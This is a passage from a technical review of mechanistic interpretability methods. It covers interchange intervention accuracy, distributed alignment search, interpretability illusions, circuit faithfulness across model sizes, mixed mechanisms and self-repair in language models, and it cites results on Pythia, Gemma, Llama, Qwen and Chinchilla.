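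The raw scores understate the difference between the algorithms. If the random rotation counts as 0 and Alpaca's task accuracy as 1, the first two algorithms score at least 1 and the other two about 0.5. This rescaling matters even more for comparisons between models. Task accuracy largely limits IIA, so a larger model that makes fewer mistakes can have a higher IIA without matching the algorithm any better. The limit is not strict, because a swap sometimes corrects one of the model's mistakes.

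### What IIA leaves untested

Causal scrubbing tests a whole explanation at once, so loss recovered usually falls if the explanation omits a mechanism. IIA tests one variable while the rest of the model runs normally, so it could still be 100% in a larger model with additional mechanisms that affect the answer, as long as they do not interfere with the swap. IIA also does not fall merely because a deeper model needs a longer explanation, since the experimenter still makes only one swap.

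A high IIA can also be nearly trivial. Mueller and colleagues swapped the entire activation vector at one token, without searching for a subspace. On their benchmark's colour questions, this gave the predicted answer in 99% to 100% of tests at the best layer in all three models they tried. At the last token of the prompt, a late layer already holds the answer the model is about to give, so replacing the whole vector there also replaces the answer. Such a result is therefore weak evidence about how the model worked out the answer.

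### DAS in nine Pythia models

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) has the fullest set of DAS results within one model family. It covers nine Pythia models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on 29 grammatical tasks. In one task, the model should continue "The author near the senators" with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are". For each task, *CausalGym* trained DAS with k = 1 on 400 pairs and tested it on 100 others.

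Their score is a log odds-ratio instead of IIA. Let p be the probabilities in the normal model and p* those after the swap, with y_b the right word for the base sentence and y_s the right word for the source:

score = log( p(y_b)/p(y_s) × p*(y_s)/p*(y_b) )

If the model prefers "is" by 20 to 1 before the swap and "are" by 20 to 1 afterwards, the score is log 400, or about 6.0. The score is 0 if the swap has no effect. Arora and colleagues took the score at the best token position in each layer, then averaged these scores over layers and tasks.

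They also ran a control with arbitrary target words. For a task where the model should output "he" or "she", for example, DAS instead had to make it output "dog" or "give". There is no reason for a model to connect these words with the sentences, so any success reflects the power of the search. Selectivity is the score on the real words minus the score on the arbitrary ones, computed at each position before taking the best.

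In the table below, width is the length of the residual stream vector, and the share in the sixth column is calculated from the two columns before it. The last column is for a linear probe, a classifier trained only to distinguish the two kinds of sentence using their activations. Arora and colleagues used the probe's weights as the direction for the swap.

| Model | Width | Task accuracy | DAS score | DAS selectivity | Selective share | Probe selectivity |
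|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 128 | 62% | 3.94 | 1.84 | 47% | 1.38 |
| Pythia-31M | 256 | 74% | 5.82 | 2.75 | 47% | 2.63 |
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 77% | 7.60 | 2.87 | 38% | 2.86 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 82% | 7.93 | 2.93 | 37% | 3.27 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 86% | 10.24 | 3.96 | 39% | 4.20 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 86% | 10.74 | 3.34 | 31% | 4.24 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 88% | 9.58 | 2.99 | 31% | 4.08 |
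| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 88% | 8.88 | 2.57 | 29% | 4.15 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 89% | 9.95 | 2.48 | 25% | 3.79 |

The DAS score rises steeply up to 410M parameters and then stays between about 9 and 11. Part of the rise probably comes from larger models being more confident. If the swap exactly reverses a model's preference, the score is 9.2 for a model that prefers the right word by 100 to 1 and 6.0 for one that prefers it by 20 to 1. The smallest models are also wrong much more often.

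From Pythia-410M to Pythia-6.9B, the DAS score falls by only 3%, but selectivity falls by 37%. The selectivity calculation implies that, at the positions where DAS did best on the real words, its average score on the arbitrary words was at least 2.1 in Pythia-14M, 6.3 in Pythia-410M and 7.5 in Pythia-6.9B. A researcher who looked only at the DAS score would miss that, in the larger models, more of the method's effect would have appeared with arbitrary words too.

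The probe results suggest that the larger models still represent the grammatical features clearly. From 410M to 6.9B parameters, the probe's selectivity falls by only 10%. The probe's training doesn't use the model's output, so the probe can't learn to push the model towards a chosen word. DAS does use the output, and Arora and colleagues attribute much of its advantage over other methods to this.

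DAS trains more parameters in a wider model, from 128 in the smallest model to 4,096 in the largest, while the training set stays at 400 pairs. Width cannot fully explain the differences in score, because Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B have the same width but different scores. The models also differ in depth, which affects an average over layers. The results cover only features with two values, such as singular and plural, and only one direction at a time.

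### Larger models from different families

Mueller and colleagues report IIA for the three largest models in their benchmark. The multiple-choice tasks separate two variables, the position of the right answer in the list and its letter. For example, the right answer might be fourth in the base question, where the letters are A to D, and second in the source question, where they are Q to T. Swapping in the source's position should make the model answer "B", while swapping in the source's letter should make it answer "R".

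The city task tests whether a swap can change one fact about a city without changing others. Each cell in the table gives the IIA of DAS averaged over layers, followed by the IIA at the best layer.

| Variable | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour questions, position | 78 / 100 | 77 / 93 | 77 / 91 |
| Colour questions, letter | 86 / 95 | 95 / 97 | 94 / 100 |
| Science questions, position | – | 76 / 88 | 74 / 84 |
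| Science questions, letter | – | 88 / 94 | 88 / 99 |
| City's continent | – | 75 / 85 | 75 / 83 |
| City's country | – | 57 / 67 | 58 / 64 |
| City's language | – | 62 / 70 | 63 / 70 |
| Carry in addition | – | 31 / 35 | 54 / 65 |

The averages for Gemma and Llama differ by no more than two points, except on addition. At the best layer, the score for the position falls slightly from the smallest model to the largest, but the score for the letter rises. Differences of a few points on the colour questions mean little, because the test sets are small.

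Tokenization is a more specific explanation than scale for the large gap on addition. Llama represents a number such as 47 as one token, but Gemma splits it into digits, so the carry may be in a different place or may not exist as a separate variable. Mueller and colleagues consider Gemma's result no better than chance and Llama's only weak evidence of success. They suggest that the models may have no carry variable or may store it in a form that a rotation cannot isolate.

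The test sets also differ between models because the benchmark removes questions that a model gets wrong. Llama solves 96% of the additions and Gemma 65%, so Gemma's IIA is measured on a smaller and probably easier set. This filtering could hide a difference between small and large models on the harder questions.

Results for still larger models are scarcer. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) compares four same-generation pairs of models with up to 72 billion parameters. It found that the strongest single-head effect was weaker in the larger model of each pair, while interchange interventions remained informative.

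### Directions that combine two effects

DAS can succeed with arbitrary words even though the model has no mechanism that connects them to the sentences. It needs a direction along which the two kinds of sentence differ, and moving along that direction must change the output in the required way. One direction might distinguish singular from plural, and an unrelated one might favour "dog" over "give". A direction halfway between them would meet both conditions.

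Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that the same thing can happen with the right words, and called the result an interpretability illusion. A swap can produce the predicted answer by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) restate the argument with Makelov and colleagues' example, a network that returns the number x it receives. Its three hidden neurons hold x, 0 and x, and its output is

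output = 2 × (second neuron) + (third neuron)

The first neuron has no effect on the output and the second is always 0, so the number reaches the output through the third. For a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the neuron values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping along the direction halfway between the first two neurons adds 2 to each, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which is what swapping x should produce, even though the third neuron is still 1.

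Makelov and colleagues proposed a test for such cases. The researcher splits the direction into a part that the next weights map to zero and a part that affects their output, then repeats the swap with only the second part. If most of the effect disappears, the original result counts as an illusion.

Wu and colleagues reply that the test also rejects good explanations. In the example, swapping the third neuron should count as genuine, and it changes the output from 1 to 5. But the part of this direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along it changes the output only to 1.8, a fifth of the full effect. They argue that activations normally vary in directions that later weights map to zero, so this result reflects how networks represent information and is not an illusion.

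The example supports their objection less well than it seems to. The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the second part at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales this part to length 1, and they expect this to strengthen the objection. But a direct calculation shows that with rescaling, the swap changes the output all the way to 5, so the third neuron passes the test. The misleading direction passes too, so rescaling does not help the test distinguish the two. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, while the genuine one keeps 20%.

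The two teams also disagree about the evidence from GPT-2. On the IOI task, Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction in MLP layers that represents which name comes first. Their IIA was between 0% and 4.2%, although the model does the task correctly 91.6% of the time. Wu and colleagues see this low IIA as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues relied instead on the fractional drop in logit difference, which reached 46.7% where the IIA was 4.2%. That measure can show a large effect when no answer changes. For example, if the swap lowers the right name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25%, and the other name has the remaining probability, the logit difference halves but the model still prefers the right name.

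This is a fair criticism of the GPT-2 evidence, but the three-neuron network still shows that perfect IIA does not establish which pathway the swap used. Wu and colleagues agree that such directions are common, and wider models have more room for them. An MLP in GPT-2 small reduces 3,072 hidden values to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer have no effect on its output. In a model with a width of 4,096 and the same proportions, there would be at least 12,288. There seems to be no published test of whether DAS uses these dimensions more often as models grow.

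### Non-linear maps and untrained networks

A rotation limits what the search can do. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without this limit and under fairly weak assumptions, some invertible map will align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that no two inputs produce the same activations in a layer and that suitable activations in each layer could produce any answer. The map can then recover the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would do and select activations that lead to that answer, so in effect the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

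The proof shows only that such a map exists, so the team also tried to learn one. On the task of comparing two equalities, a non-linear map reached an IIA above 80% in a small network with random weights, where chance is about 50%. IIA improved when the map itself had more hidden units and when the swap included more coordinates, so it can rise because the search becomes more powerful. Since both changes were to the map and the swap, the experiment does not show that wider networks are easier to align.

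Sutter and colleagues then studied Pythia models from 31 million to 410 million parameters on IOI. The algorithm has one variable, whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a non-linear map, the IIA was nearly perfect at every size in untrained models with random weights. In trained models, it was lower for the 31M and 70M models, which never learn the task, than for the larger ones. The untrained models scored even higher without implementing the algorithm, so the higher IIA of the larger trained models doesn't show that they implement it better. The team suggests that the small trained models scored lower because training makes their activations harder for the map to use.

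Rotations did much better on this control. In Pythia-410M, the IIA of a linear map stayed low early in training and rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy on the task, which it sometimes exceeded. Arora and colleagues found an effect with DAS in an untrained Pythia-1B, but they measured a log odds-ratio, which can rise without changing the model's preferred answer, whereas IIA counts only changes in the answer. Linear DAS therefore has some protection against false success, but researchers still need to run the control.

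Using a linear map still assumes something about how models store information. Sutter and colleagues point to evidence that some concepts, such as the days of the week, have circular or other non-linear representations. If a larger model stored a variable that way, DAS could miss it. A more flexible map might find the variable or make it appear to exist when it doesn't, and IIA alone is not enough to tell which. Arad and colleagues report that one team in the 2025 shared task made substantial gains in locating causal variables with low-dimensional and non-linear projections, and the same uncertainty applies to those gains.

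### Giving the search equal room

To compare IIA across model sizes, researchers have to decide how to set k. Specifying a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space takes k × (d − k) free parameters, and this table shows how quickly that number grows.

| Width d | Size of swap k | Share k/d | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 64 | 6.25% | 61,440 |
| 4,096 | 64 | 1.56% | 258,048 |
| 4,096 | 256 | 6.25% | 983,040 |

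Keeping k fixed gives the search about four times as much freedom in the wider model, and keeping the share fixed gives it 16 times as much. A fixed k could also be too small if the larger model spreads the variable over more dimensions. Boundless DAS avoids an arbitrary choice of k, but the number of dimensions swapped may then differ between models, so researchers need to report it alongside the IIA.

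Neither rule gives the search equal freedom across model sizes, so researchers need controls at every size. Running the search on a network with random weights shows what it can achieve when the network has learned nothing. Using a random rotation shows what a swap of the same size achieves without any search. In the Alpaca study, Wu and colleagues also tried to align the variables at a token before the price, where the model could not yet have computed them.

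Shuffled and arbitrary labels test for different errors. Shuffling the labels among the sentences removes any connection between a sentence and its label, so DAS can succeed only by memorising the training pairs, and its score on new pairs should be close to chance. The arbitrary words used by Arora and colleagues still follow the real division between singular and plural, or between "he" and "she". DAS can therefore learn a rule that works on new pairs, which is why testing on separate examples did not remove the effect.

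How much the test examples differ from the training examples also matters. In Sutter and colleagues' main IOI experiment, the map worked on new test sentences, but the IIA was low when the training and test sentences used different names. The map had apparently learned something about particular names rather than a general variable for their order. By contrast, the alignments in Alpaca kept an IIA of around 85% even in tests that differed substantially from the training data, which is better evidence that the model uses the variables.

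### Low scores from failed searches

A low IIA can come from the search rather than the model. On the science questions in Gemma, DAS scored 94% for the answer letter at its best layer, but swapping the whole activation vector scored 100%, so the six-point gap came from the training or the limit on k. For the carry variable in Gemma, choosing individual neurons scored up to 43%, compared with 35% for DAS, although DAS can in principle choose individual neurons too if k is large enough.

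The search for an alignment is in some respects more likely to fail in larger models. In Alpaca, the rotation matrix for one token has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about 16.8 million. Wu and colleagues ran each search from three random starting points and reported the best result, because gradient descent can get stuck on a poor solution. They warn that when a search finds no alignment, it may easily have missed one. If researchers give every model the same number of training steps and starting points, the largest may score worst only because its search is furthest from finished.

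Researchers may also run the search at the wrong token or layer. Arora and colleagues traced how Pythia-1B uses a negative subject such as "No athlete that loved the ministers" to predict "any" later in the sentence. The information moves to "that" in early layers, to the auxiliary verb in middle layers and to the main verb in later ones. In a deeper model, these moves could happen at different relative depths, so a test at the same token and relative depth might find the variable in one model and miss it in the other.

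Swapping the whole vector at the same place can help locate the problem. If that swap produces the predicted answer and DAS does not, the search or the choice of k has probably failed. If the whole-vector swap also fails, the variable may be elsewhere, or the swap may have changed other variables too. On the colour questions, for example, the whole-vector score for the position of the answer was 99% in Qwen, 77% in Gemma and 68% in Llama at the best layer, while the DAS scores were 100%, 93% and 91%. The whole-vector score therefore fell 31 points from the smallest model to the largest, but the fall was only 9 points when DAS separated the position from the letter.

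## A different mechanism in the larger model

Even with a good search and a fair test, a larger model may score lower because it does the task in a different way. This is hard to establish, partly because "a different way" can mean several things.

### What counts as a different mechanism

A mechanism here means an algorithm, which is a set of intermediate variables and the rules for combining them. Two models use different mechanisms if they compute different intermediate variables or combine the same ones differently. Models that carry out the same steps in different attention heads still share a mechanism.

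Whether two mechanisms are the same also depends on the level of detail. "Output the right name" describes every model that can do IOI, so at that level they are all the same. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, therefore fix a level of detail and call two algorithms equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They tested a measure based on this idea with hand-programmed transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six programs sorted the list and two looked for duplicates. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means equivalent, pairs of different sorting programs averaged 0.43, while pairs of a sorting program and a duplicate-finding program averaged 0.01. Two sorting programs share a mechanism only if it is described coarsely, so anyone who claims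 that a mechanism has changed needs to specify the level of detail.

A larger model may keep the algorithm and change only its location. In "What did the guitarist play?", the word "what" is the object of "play", although it comes earlier. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) examines links of this kind in Pythia and Gemma models. Models with more layers processed these links in earlier layers, but at each size, different sentence constructions relied on a shared mechanism. Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B, which have the same number of layers, gave similar results. The change in layers suggests that a test at one fixed layer could score lower in a deeper model merely because the processing happens in a different layer. However, the mechanism is shared between constructions within one model, which does not prove that small and large models use the same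 algorithm.

A component can also perform the same operation in two models but play a different role in each. Copy-suppression heads, for example, work against the correct name in GPT-2 small and in favour of it in Pythia.

The clearest example of a real change of algorithm comes from Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* They trained models to read a series of reshuffles of a few objects and predict the resulting order. Some models learned to merge neighbouring reshuffles, so that the stretch covered by each merged step doubles with every layer. Others first computed whether the reshuffles add up to an odd or even number of swaps, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then used merging to find the rest. The second algorithm therefore has an extra variable, the parity of the swaps. A linear probe can read the parity of the whole series after a fixed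 number of layers in these models, whereas under pure merging, the number of layers needed to read it grows with the length of the series.

Finally, a larger model may keep the smaller model's algorithm and add another. For example, a model that uses Ann's position in a list to retrieve what she loves might also learn to look up the clause that contains her name.

### From a lower score to a different algorithm

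The argument that a lower score reveals a different algorithm has four premises:

1. Both models can do the same task.
2. Their scores are comparable.
3. The search was adequate in both models.
4. The replacement activations come from the same inputs and remove the same information in both models.

The conclusion is that the larger model uses a different algorithm. Each premise faces at least one objection from the studies so far.

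| Premise | Objection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same task | The smaller model may be unable to do it | Pythia-70M never learns IOI |
| Comparable scores | The same edge budget may be generous in one model and tight in the other | 500 edges are 38% of Pythia-70M's graph and 0.6% of Pythia-1.4B's |
| Adequate search | The search may get worse as models grow | On copying in Pythia-1.4B, EAP-IG circuits reach 2% accuracy and ACDC circuits of the same size 88% |
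| Same replacement inputs | The same inputs may test different steps in the two models | A counterfactual that also repeats a name misses any component that only detects repetition, and one model may depend on such components more |

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. The larger model could spread the same algorithm over more components or use the same two algorithms in different proportions.

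The difference could also come from chance. Across a range of model sizes and architectures, Li and colleagues found the same two algorithms for tracking reshuffles, and which one a model learned was highly random. If a researcher finds different algorithms in one small model and one large model, the random starting weights may explain the difference. Ruling that out would require several training runs at each size.

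### When the smaller model cannot do the task

Sometimes the smaller model has no faithfulness score. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers subjects from high school biology to professional accounting. The team scored three models of the same family on the letter they chose (A, B, C or D) and, separately, on the answer text to which they assigned the highest probability. Guessing would give 25%.

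| Model size | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 27% |
| 7B | 26% | 32% |
| 70B | 68% | 65% |

The 7B model has some of the knowledge but cannot use it to pick the correct letter. The team confirmed this with questions that require no knowledge, just matching a given word to one of the options. Only the 70B model did better than chance. The smaller models gave the four letters equal probability, so they had learned to answer with a letter but not how to choose the right one.

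A faithfulness score would be meaningless for the 7B model, because a circuit would have almost no performance to preserve. The study therefore shows that a capability appeared somewhere between 7 and 70 billion parameters in this family, but it doesn't show that the smaller model uses a different mechanism, since the mechanism may simply be missing.

The size at which the capability appears may not mean much either. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that smaller models fail because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is inherently hard to learn. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark supports this, since it includes multiple-choice questions about colours for Qwen-2.5 0.5B, a model less than a hundredth of Chinchilla's size. Researchers might still be able to compare sizes if they first trained the small models on such questions.

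The team looked for components of the 70B model whose output directly raises the logit of the correct letter. Of about 5,200 heads and MLPs, 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. To test these 45 components together, the team ran the model on one question but replaced their activations with those from another question with a different answer. The model then chose the second question's letter nearly as well as when it was run on that question normally. The answer must therefore pass through these components, but the test provides little information about how the model computes it, because all 45 act near the end of the computation.

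The most interesting of the 45 are the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the right letter and copy it. The team proposes that these heads match a feature meaning "Nth item in a list". On questions labelled A to D, they could compress the queries and keys of these heads to three dimensions without hurting performance. When they replaced the labels with random capital letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With numbers as labels, the full model did badly too, and these heads seemed to contribute nothing.

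The "Nth item" explanation is therefore only partly right, and the heads also depend on the particular letters A to D. The score falls within one model when the inputs change, so the fall is not evidence about model size. Researchers could easily mistake it for such evidence if they tested a small model on ordinary labels and a large one on random labels. Lieberum and colleagues leave open whether other models use the same algorithm.

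### Stages that fit in part

Many hypotheses are only partly right about a model. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, without errors. They used DAS to look for seven possible variables in each layer: each number alone, each sum of two numbers, and the total.

The model held the three numbers separately up to layer 4 and held only their total by layer 11. In between, several hypotheses partly fit, and the two best were that the model had already added X and Y and that Z was still separate. The total had an IIA of 100% in every layer, but only because the swap was large enough to carry everything that affects the answer.

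Pîslar and colleagues note that an IIA of 70% in such a case could mean that the hypothesis is mostly right or that it is completely misleading. They assign different inputs to different hypotheses and count how many inputs the hypotheses can cover together at a required IIA. On a second task, with 64 logical expressions such as "not (true and false)", single hypotheses covered at most half of the inputs at an IIA of 100%, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. At a required IIA of 80%, single hypotheses covered all the inputs, so a researcher using that standard would see no reason to look for a second hypothesis.

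The method favors combinations of hypotheses over single ones because it assigns inputs to hypotheses according to which swaps succeeded. It also produces only a list of inputs, not a rule for predicting which hypothesis describes the network on a given input.

In a comparison between model sizes, a worse fit for the hypothesis "X and Y are already added" could also arise just because the deeper model adds them at a different relative depth.

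### Two algorithms in changing proportions

Suppose a small model and a large one both contain algorithms A and B. The small model uses A on 90% of inputs, and the large model uses it on 60%. A hypothesis that includes only A might score 0.9 in the small model and 0.6 in the large one, even though both models have the same algorithms.

Interchange interventions could exaggerate the difference between the models. Swapping A's variable works as predicted only if the model uses A on both the base input and the source input. With random pairs, this happens 81% of the time in the small model and 36% in the large one, so the IIA could fall by 45 points when the use of A falls by 30.

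Language models do seem to mix algorithms in this way. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how models recall which items in a text belong together. For example, a text might list what four people love: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea. The model then has to answer what Tim loves. The team replaced the activation at the last token with one from a prompt where the pairs are Joe and ale, Ann and pie, Pete and jam, and Tim and tea, and where the question is about Ann. The answer shows which mechanism carried the information:

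- "Jam" indicates a positional mechanism. Ann comes second in the new list, and the second item in the original list is jam.
- "Ale" indicates a lexical mechanism, which looks for Ann's name in the original list.
- "Pie" indicates a reflexive mechanism, in which the model has stored a pointer to the word "pie" itself.
- "Tea" means that the swap had no effect.

The model could also have answered "pie" because the swap copied the finished answer. To check, the team used new prompts in which the second answer, such as "cod", did not appear in the original list. If the answer were already present at this layer, the swap would have made the model answer "cod". It did not, but the same swap one layer later did.

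Earlier studies of lists with two or three groups found that position alone describes the behaviour well. With 20 groups, position still dominates at the beginning and end, but in the middle it accounts for only about 20% of the behaviour of Gemma-2 2B. The positional signal there spreads across neighbouring groups, and the other two mechanisms supply a sharper signal.

The team then predicted the whole distribution of answers with a formula that adds the three signals. The score for group i is

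Y(i) = w_P × N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_L × [i = i_L] + w_R × [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the three mechanisms point to, N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and each bracket is 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. The weights for the lexical and reflexive signals and the curve's width σ vary with the place in the list. The table shows how similar the predicted and actual distributions are, where 1 means identical. The figures are for questions about musicians and their instruments, averaged over three versions of the question.

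| Hypothesis | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen-2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Blurred position only | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Exact position only | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| All groups equally likely | 0.50 | 0.56 |

The hypothesis that the model uses exact position scores slightly worse than assuming that every group is equally likely. But removing position from the full formula lowers the score in Gemma from 0.95 to 0.67, so the model does use position, though less precisely than the hypothesis claims. A researcher who tested only the exact hypothesis could easily miss this. If the positional signal were more blurred in a larger model, the exact hypothesis would score lower there even if the algorithm were the same.

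These two models come from different families, so the differences between the columns cannot be attributed to size. The exact-position score is 0.11 higher in Qwen, but the score for equal likelihood is also 0.06 higher, so part of the difference may just reflect more spread-out answers.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also ran the swaps on nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and found the same three mechanisms in all of them. They published fit scores for only the two models in the table, but plots for the four Qwen models, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, show that the positional mechanism gets stronger with size. In that family, even without a new mechanism, a hypothesis based on position alone would probably score better in larger models, and one based on the lexical mechanism alone would probably score worse.

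### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva offer a way to compare two models without first explaining either. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. They then check whether a model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. Representations are close if a linear map converts one into the other with little error. The two models score 1 if the other model is closer about half the time, and 0 if a model is always closer to its own variant.

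Sun and Toneva applied this method to IOI in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. The average score was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between families. By this measure, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B use equivalent algorithms. Sun and Toneva also cite a 2024 study by Merullo and colleagues, which found the same IOI circuit in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. This is evidence against the earlier hint that the final step differs in GPT-2 medium.

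This is useful evidence that the algorithm for IOI does not change over this range of sizes, but models in the same family share training data and a tokenizer, which could make their representations similar whatever algorithm they use. The hand-programmed transformers show that the measure can distinguish known algorithms. A stronger control would use two trained models from one family that are known to solve a task differently. The measure also depends on earlier studies having correctly identified the components outside the circuit.

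### A test that could establish a change

A low score for one hypothesis is weak evidence for an untested alternative. Researchers would get better evidence by scoring two rival hypotheses in both models on the same inputs. Suppose hypothesis A's score falls from 0.9 in the smaller model to 0.6 in the larger one, while hypothesis B's rises from 0.5 to 0.8. A metric that gives all circuits lower scores in larger models cannot explain B's rise. If B's score had also fallen, from 0.5 to 0.3, such an artifact would remain a good explanation.

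The comparison is fair only if both hypotheses may use the same number of components, or the same number of dimensions in a swap. Otherwise B could do better in the larger model just because it is allowed more of them. Researchers should also score a combination of A and B. If B works no better than chance in the smaller model, the larger model has probably gained an algorithm. If the combination works equally well in both models, they probably contain the same two algorithms in different proportions.

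The rival hypotheses should also predict different mistakes. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, show how this can work in models they trained. Each model is given an example of arbitrary tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB, then has to complete a new pair of tokens to follow the same pattern. A model can represent the abstract rule or rely on which tokens usually appear as A and which as B.

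To distinguish these, the team subtracted the average activation for one role at the third token, added the average for the other role, and counted how often the model switched to the other rule's answer. They also varied how many tokens appeared in only one role during training. The intervention worked on 98% of prompts when every token had appeared in both roles, but on almost none when every token had appeared in only one, even though accuracy on ordinary test prompts was near its maximum in both cases.

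Models trained on a vocabulary of 100 tokens, each with a fixed role, failed when those roles were reversed, as expected if they relied on the usual roles. Both the intervention and these mistakes support that conclusion, which no test on ordinary prompts could have reached. All of these models had the same dimensions as GPT-2 small, so the training data alone can change the mechanism. A crossed test for the effect of size therefore needs models trained on the same data.

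It also needs models at comparable stages of training. With small vocabularies, Li and Webb found that models first solved the task without the abstract rule and developed it only well after they had become accurate. If a small model and a large one made this change at different points in training, a comparison between those points would find different mechanisms, and a later one might not. There seems to be no published crossed test over a range of language model sizes, but the 154 checkpoints of each Pythia model would let researchers check whether a difference between two sizes lasts as training continues.

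## The same mechanism spread over more components

A larger model could run the same algorithm as a smaller one but use more attention heads for each step. Its faithfulness scores would then differ from the smaller model's, and how they differ would depend on whether the extra heads each compute part of a step or can replace one another.

### Spreading and redundancy

Suppose one head in a small model supplies the whole signal that favours "Mary" over "John". In a large model, four heads might each supply a quarter of the signal (spreading), or two heads might each be able to supply all of it (redundancy).

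| Test | Four heads, a quarter each | Two heads, either one enough |
|---|---|---|
| Signal kept by a one-head circuit | 25% | 100% |
| Signal lost on ablating one head | 25% | 0% |
| Signal lost on ablating all the heads | 100% | 100% |
| Smallest circuits that keep the whole signal | One, with all four heads | Two, with one head each |

Spreading a mechanism over more heads lowers sufficiency if the circuit can keep only a fixed number of them. Redundancy doesn't affect sufficiency, but it makes each head look unnecessary and lets more than one circuit pass the same test. If an algorithm has three steps and two interchangeable heads for each, there are eight perfect three-head circuits, and two random choices among them will share half their heads on average. With four interchangeable heads per step, there are 64 such circuits, and the average overlap falls to a quarter. This may partly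 explain why repeated searches in the larger Pythia models return different edges that work equally well.

Ablating heads together helps to distinguish spreading from redundancy. Under pure spreading, the joint damage equals the sum of the damages from ablating each head alone, while under redundancy it is larger. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has some of both, since three name movers share the copying and eight backup heads can take it over. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that ablating the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

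### How self-repair works

After Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They prompted the model for facts, such as which sport a person plays, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. Its total effect is how much ablating the layer lowers that logit.

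The total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablation also disrupts any later layers that use the output. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues called this self-repair the Hydra effect. The model was trained without dropout, so self-repair can arise without it. The study covers only one model, so it cannot show whether the effect changes with model size.

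Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text:

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many heads in later layers, across several model families and sizes, but did not establish a trend with size. The amount varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect.

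Self-repair can come from backup heads that begin to do the missing work, or from components that normally oppose the answer. When an experimenter ablates the heads that predict a token, copy-suppression heads have less to suppress, and the token's logit partly recovers. Similarly, some MLP neurons erase part of what earlier components wrote, and they erase less when those components are ablated.

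Some of the repair needs no response from any head or neuron. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length as a vector. If the ablated head's output pointed in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, the stream becomes shorter, and dividing by the smaller number S′ enlarges everything that remains. For a head whose output no later head or MLP reads,

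change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the loss of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for 30% of the self-repair of direct effects. Normalisation has less effect on the logit difference, because it multiplies the gap between two logits. Increasing GPT-2 small's average gap of 3.56 by 2% adds only 0.07.

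### The same damage in six Pythia models

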